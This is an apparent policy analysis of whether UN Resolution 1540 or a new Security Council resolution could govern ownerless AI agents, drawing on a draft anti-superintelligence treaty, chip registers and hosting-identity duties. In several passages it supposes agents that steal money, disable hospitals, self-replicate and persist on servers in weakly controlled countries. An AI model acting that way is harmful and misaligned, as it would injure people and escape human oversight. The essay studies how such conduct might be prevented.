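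The virus model is harder to classify. The UN Security Council's definition of "related materials" includes technology on a national control list that "could be used" to design the weapons. If a government put virus-design models on its list, they would seem to qualify, at least in that country. Nicolini thinks AI cannot be a related material because governments have always understood the term to mean things like toxins, chemical ingredients and special equipment, but the Council's wording is broader. Punzi also goes too far in suggesting that the resolution leaves out dual-use technology, which is a fair description of the rule on delivery but not of the rule on materials.

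Even on the broadest reading, Resolution 1540 does not cover an AI system that empties bank accounts or disables hospitals, because neither act involves a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

### Whether an agent could be an "entity"

Resolution 1540 limits non-state actors to individuals and entities. A program is not an individual, so an AI agent could qualify only as an "entity", which is a looser term. The UN Security Council gave terrorist groups on UN lists as examples of non-state actors, and illegal armed groups normally have no legal personality. Lack of legal personality therefore cannot by itself exclude an AI agent.

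The better argument against including AI agents is that a terrorist group consists of people. Resolution 1540 requires states to adopt and enforce laws forbidding non-state actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Police can enforce such a law against the group's members, but not against a program that has no owner. The Security Council probably did not mean in 2004 to make states prohibit something they could not punish.

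Whether an AI agent counts as an "entity" under Resolution 1540 makes only a limited practical difference. If it did, states would have to punish anyone who knowingly financed its attempt to obtain a chemical weapon. But states must control sensitive goods whoever the customer is, so a supplier who needs an export licence still needs one when the customer is a program. A resolution on AI could avoid the question by placing its duties on the people and companies that supply, host and pay agents.

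### Amending the resolution or writing a new one

Punzi recommends widening Resolution 1540 to cover AI's effects on the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, with guidelines to help states apply it. Punzi also suggests that AI could itself become a weapon of mass destruction, for example by producing propaganda that destabilises a country. This stretches the term too far. Rules for guarding and counting materials would do little against propaganda, and some governments would welcome an international duty to suppress it.

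Nicolini sets out two options. The Council could amend Resolution 1540 by adding AI to its definitions, requiring national laws on AI-enabled weapons and broadening the 1540 Committee's mandate. This would build on duties familiar to governments, but technologically advanced states would probably resist it, and it might overextend the resolution. The Council could instead adopt a new resolution on emerging technologies, which could also control access to the cloud computing used to train AI and create international oversight of private developers. Nicolini expects a new resolution to fit the technology better but take longer, perhaps years.

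A new resolution seems preferable to amending Resolution 1540. An amendment would also need nine votes and no vetoes, so it would not be much easier to pass. It would add work for a committee that had no chair for much of 2026, and it would let governments reopen debate over duties on nuclear materials that they currently accept.

A new resolution would need to define its subject carefully, as the main example in Nicolini's study shows. UN experts reported in 2021 that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone may have attacked people in Libya the year before without human control, though this remains disputed. Nicolini counts it as an AI weapon in the hands of a non-state group. But Turkey was supporting Libya's UN-recognised government, and a militia acting under that government's lawful authority would not be a non-state actor under the 1540 definition. Someone also chose to launch the drone. A rule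 on which autonomous weapons armed forces may use would not establish who must stop a program that nobody is directing, which is the purpose of a rule on ownerless agents.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

A much more ambitious proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists, the draft limits the number of computing operations developers may use to train one.

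| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training on site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |

The upper limit is strict enough that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. The draft also treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended.

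Each government would have to enforce these limits at home. It would need an agency to stay in contact with researchers in related fields, punish forbidden research and contain accidental dangerous discoveries. Within 120 days, the government would have to find every group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 for all sixteen in 2025) and bring them into declared facilities. It would then have to update its register of these chips at least every 90 days.

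Treaty members would generally not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside the treaty. Those states could still rent computing capacity in member states, under monitoring. Scher and colleagues hope that access to chips will persuade governments to join. A government that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and either hand over its large clusters or disable them permanently.

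If sanctions and other pressure failed, any member with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved, whether in a member or non-member state. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and a council, initially the United States and China, would review each attack.

The legal basis for the trade measures is much stronger than that for the use of force. A government can usually refuse to sell chips to a country unless it has promised otherwise in a trade agreement. But a treaty cannot remove a non-member's legal protection against attack. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which permits force in response to an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. If the treaty's members promised each other not to treat bombing a non-member as aggression, that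 promise would not bind the country they bombed. The Security Council could authorise force against a non-member, which is one reason to prefer a Council resolution for any duty that must bind every state.

The draft would also do little about most ownerless agents. An agent that runs an existing model on a few chips does not train anything, so it could steal money for years without breaking the main limits.

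### Resolution 1540 rewritten for AI

A duty aimed at ownerless agents could borrow the structure of Resolution 1540. Each of its main clauses has a possible equivalent.

| Part of Resolution 1540 | Possible equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No support (paragraph 1) | Governments give no money, computing capacity or models to people who unlawfully release dangerous agents | A government can hide its link to an agent |
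| Prohibition (paragraph 2) | Deploying an agent with no responsible owner is a crime, as is knowingly hosting or financing one | There may be nobody to punish, and knowledge is hard to prove |
| Accounting (paragraph 3(a)) | Each state keeps a register of large chip clusters and the most dangerous models | Nobody can count the copies of a published model |
| Physical protection (paragraph 3(b)) | Developers guard their data centres and unpublished models | A thief can copy a model and leave the original in place |
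| Border controls (paragraph 3(c)) | Officials can seize smuggled chips and suspend unlawful servers | Software does not pass through customs |
| Export controls (paragraph 3(d)) | Exporters need licences for AI chips and unpublished models, and cloud companies must identify foreign customers | Customers can use front companies, or rent chips that never leave the country |

The definition of a non-state actor would be an immediate problem, because it can include ordinary companies. Few private companies want to build nuclear weapons, but private companies build most advanced AI. A simple ban on non-state actors having dangerous AI would therefore apply to the leading developers until their governments licensed them.

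Licensing would solve that problem, but a government could comply by licensing everyone who applied, much as some countries register ships they hardly supervise. So the resolution would need to set minimum conditions for a licence. A developer might have to protect its models from theft, show that it can shut down its agents, and make sure every agent has an owner whom the authorities can find.

The prohibition alone would be too weak. The port state that let a reactor vessel through had a criminal law, but its police could not prove what the trading firm knew. A hosting company could also say it did not know its customer was an agent. A duty to identify customers before renting them a powerful server would remove the need to prove knowledge, because failing to check would itself break the law.

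An AI resolution would also need an emergency clause, which Resolution 1540 lacks. An agent may finish an attack in less than an hour, whereas smuggling a reactor vessel takes weeks. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose short deadlines, but they still allow a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and 24 hours to admit inspectors. Every state would need officials on duty at all hours with the power to suspend a server, save a copy of the agent and its records, and warn other countries. The two cybercrime treaties already provide for such contact points, but mainly to preserve evidence.

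Monitoring would have to go beyond a table of laws like the 1540 matrix. Nicolini suggests auditing software and overseeing access to cloud computing. The superintelligence draft proposes inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use in data centres. It would also have officials rerun some declared tasks to check that the operator described them honestly. A cheaper test for ownerless agents would be to run a harmless unregistered agent in each country, with the government's consent, and measure how long the authorities took to find it.

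### Chips and copies

Of the things an AI agent needs, large chip clusters are among the easiest for governments to control. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, that only ASML makes a machine essential to producing them, and that two or three companies supply most of the necessary memory. China's growing domestic industry is a partial exception.

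Smaller clusters are also harder to find. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips uses too much electricity to hide easily, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. They set the limit at sixteen chips because that many would take about a week to reach the lower training limit but two years to reach the upper one.

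That margin could shrink quickly. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. If this continued for three years, sixteen chips could do in about 27 days the training that takes them two years today. The draft therefore restricts both training and research into making it more efficient. Without the restriction on research, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers.

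An open-weight model is much harder to control than a cluster, because anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Nicolini finds that the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of governments coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, does not account for open-source AI, and that even the European Union's more advanced export rules cannot govern open-source models.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using models that developers have already released. They would only prevent large modifications, by limiting further training of older models to 10²³ operations. The limit might stop an agent's model from becoming much more capable, but it would not stop the agent from running.

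Controls on open-weight models therefore have to come before release. A resolution could require each state to test its most capable models and forbid the release of any that could run and copy themselves without help. This would have a drawback, since open models let researchers examine AI independently and let poorer countries use it without depending on a foreign company. Banning only the most dangerous models would preserve most of these benefits, but governments would have to agree on the tests, and a model that passed might become more dangerous once people gave it better tools.

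### When one state stays open

If each of the 193 UN members has a 99% chance of closing its territory to unlawful hosting, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is about 14% (0.99^193). On average, about two countries stay open, and an agent may need only one. If only ten countries need to succeed, the chance that all ten do is about 90%.

| Chance that each country succeeds | All of ten countries | All of 193 countries |
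|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 90% | 14% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 82% |

To match the chance that ten countries all stay closed when each is 99% likely to, 193 countries could each fail only about once in 1,900 attempts. If the 99% is a yearly chance and each year is independent, even ten countries have only a 37% chance of all staying closed for ten years in a row.

The calculation is useful mainly for showing how quickly small failures add up, because it assumes that countries fail independently, and they often fail for the same reason. Hosting companies around the world might use the same software to check their customers, and one flaw in it could open dozens of countries on the same day. If all 193 countries always succeeded or failed together, they would all be closed 99% of the time and all open the other 1%.

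As more countries turn away unlawful customers, those customers have fewer places to go and will pay more to the countries that still accept them. A poor government may therefore be tempted to keep accepting them. Outside pressure can counter that temptation, as listing countries with weak controls does in finance.

An average can also hide one very weak country, which criminals would look for. If 192 countries were certain to close and the last had a 50% chance, the average would be 99.7%, but the chance that all 193 would close would be only 50%.

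One open country may not be a disaster, however. If it has few servers and a slow connection, it can host only a limited number of agents. Other states can also block its traffic and freeze the agents' money. An open country with large data centres would be far more dangerous.

The number of countries that need to act depends on what governments are trying to control. Few countries have the chips to train the most capable models, so preventing a dangerous release would require action by closer to ten countries than 193. Once a model is public, it can run on ordinary rented servers almost anywhere, so stopping its misuse would require action by all 193. This is a strong argument for focusing most effort before release, though a duty on every state would still be necessary for models that are already public.

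### What governments might agree to

Resolution 1540 passed partly because the permanent members all wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and did not have to give up their own. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes how a broader plan to counter proliferation became a narrower code of conduct that all five could accept. They would probably narrow an AI resolution in the same way, and some would have more to lose than they did with 1540, because their companies and armed forces already depend on the technology.

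In September 2026, on the 25th anniversary of the 11 September attacks, the Security Council adopted a presidential statement on terrorism. Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the Council expressed deep concern about terrorists' use of new technologies, including drones, and emphasised that states need to cooperate against such use. All fifteen members must agree to a presidential statement, but it does not impose duties on states the way Resolution 1540 does.

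Even this statement was apparently difficult to agree on. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) describes it as the Council's first on terrorism in five years and mentions reportedly tense talks over the language on technology. Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones* quotes a call for "an effective system" against terrorist use of AI and other technologies, but calls the document a press statement, which would not be binding either. Whatever its form, the statement addressed people who use AI, not agents that nobody controls.

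Six days later, Russia and China vetoed the panel of experts on Iran. The Council agreed that terrorists' use of technology was a problem but remained divided over who should monitor a set of existing rules. This is a bad sign for an AI duty, which would depend heavily on monitoring.

The United States and China would have to support any serious duty. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to stop developing AI, and proposed a gradual approach. The two governments could begin by promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections, which would build on their 2024 agreement to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. Next, before any binding limits, they could set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential information each year about their most powerful systems,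 and give notice of the largest training runs.

A narrow duty to control ownerless agents may be easier to negotiate than a halt to superintelligence. It would not stop either country's companies from building better models, and neither government gains from an ownerless agent that might attack it next. The obstacle is that both governments may want to use agents secretly, and rules that help police trace a criminal's agent would also help them trace a government's.

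### Great powers, surveillance and cost

Pakistan complained in 2004 that five nuclear powers should not oversee everyone else's controls. The draft superintelligence treaty is open to a similar complaint, because the United States and China would be the only initial members of its governing council and could amend the treaty for everyone by agreement between the two of them. A Brazilian company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to give the treaty's technical staff access to its code and data and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

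Scher and colleagues reply that these two countries lead in AI, that no agreement could work without them, and that the council could admit others. Their draft is also fairer than Resolution 1540 in one respect, because it would ban the largest training runs in the United States and China too. But it does not explain why other governments should accept amendments they had no vote on. Requiring a majority of members to approve major amendments would address much of the complaint, but would slow changes.

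Surveillance is also a serious concern. The draft would let officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. It would also ban teaching or publishing certain research. Scher and colleagues answer that only about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, that very few individuals own more than sixteen advanced chips, and that careful limits could prevent abuse. They add that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, which would be a much greater danger to freedom.

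That reply is less helpful for a duty on ownerless agents, which could affect anyone who rents a server. Such a duty should therefore focus on identifying customers rather than monitoring what they do. A hosting company can check that a real person is responsible for an account without reading the files on it. Officials should need a specific reason, such as evidence of an attack, before they look further. Even identity checks would harm some people, including dissidents who need to run a website anonymously, so small, inexpensive servers might be exempt.

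Poor states would find such a duty hard to meet, as they have with Resolution 1540. Nicolini reports that developing countries fear exclusion from negotiations on AI weapons, although such weapons are often tested in their regions. Under the superintelligence draft, the members of the governing council would pay for the central organisation, but every state would have to pay for its own agency. A country with few AI specialists would struggle to inspect a data centre, and experience with Resolution 1540 suggests that it could wait years for help.

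The duties could instead depend on which computing clusters and AI companies each country has. Every state would need a criminal law, a duty on hosting companies to identify their customers, and an office that could suspend a server at any hour. Only states with large clusters would need registers and inspectors, and only those whose companies train the most capable models would need to test the models before release. A small country could then meet its obligations with a short statute and a few trained officials. If a company wanted to build a large data centre there, the country would take on the more expensive duties, and it could make the company pay for the inspectors as a condition of the licence.
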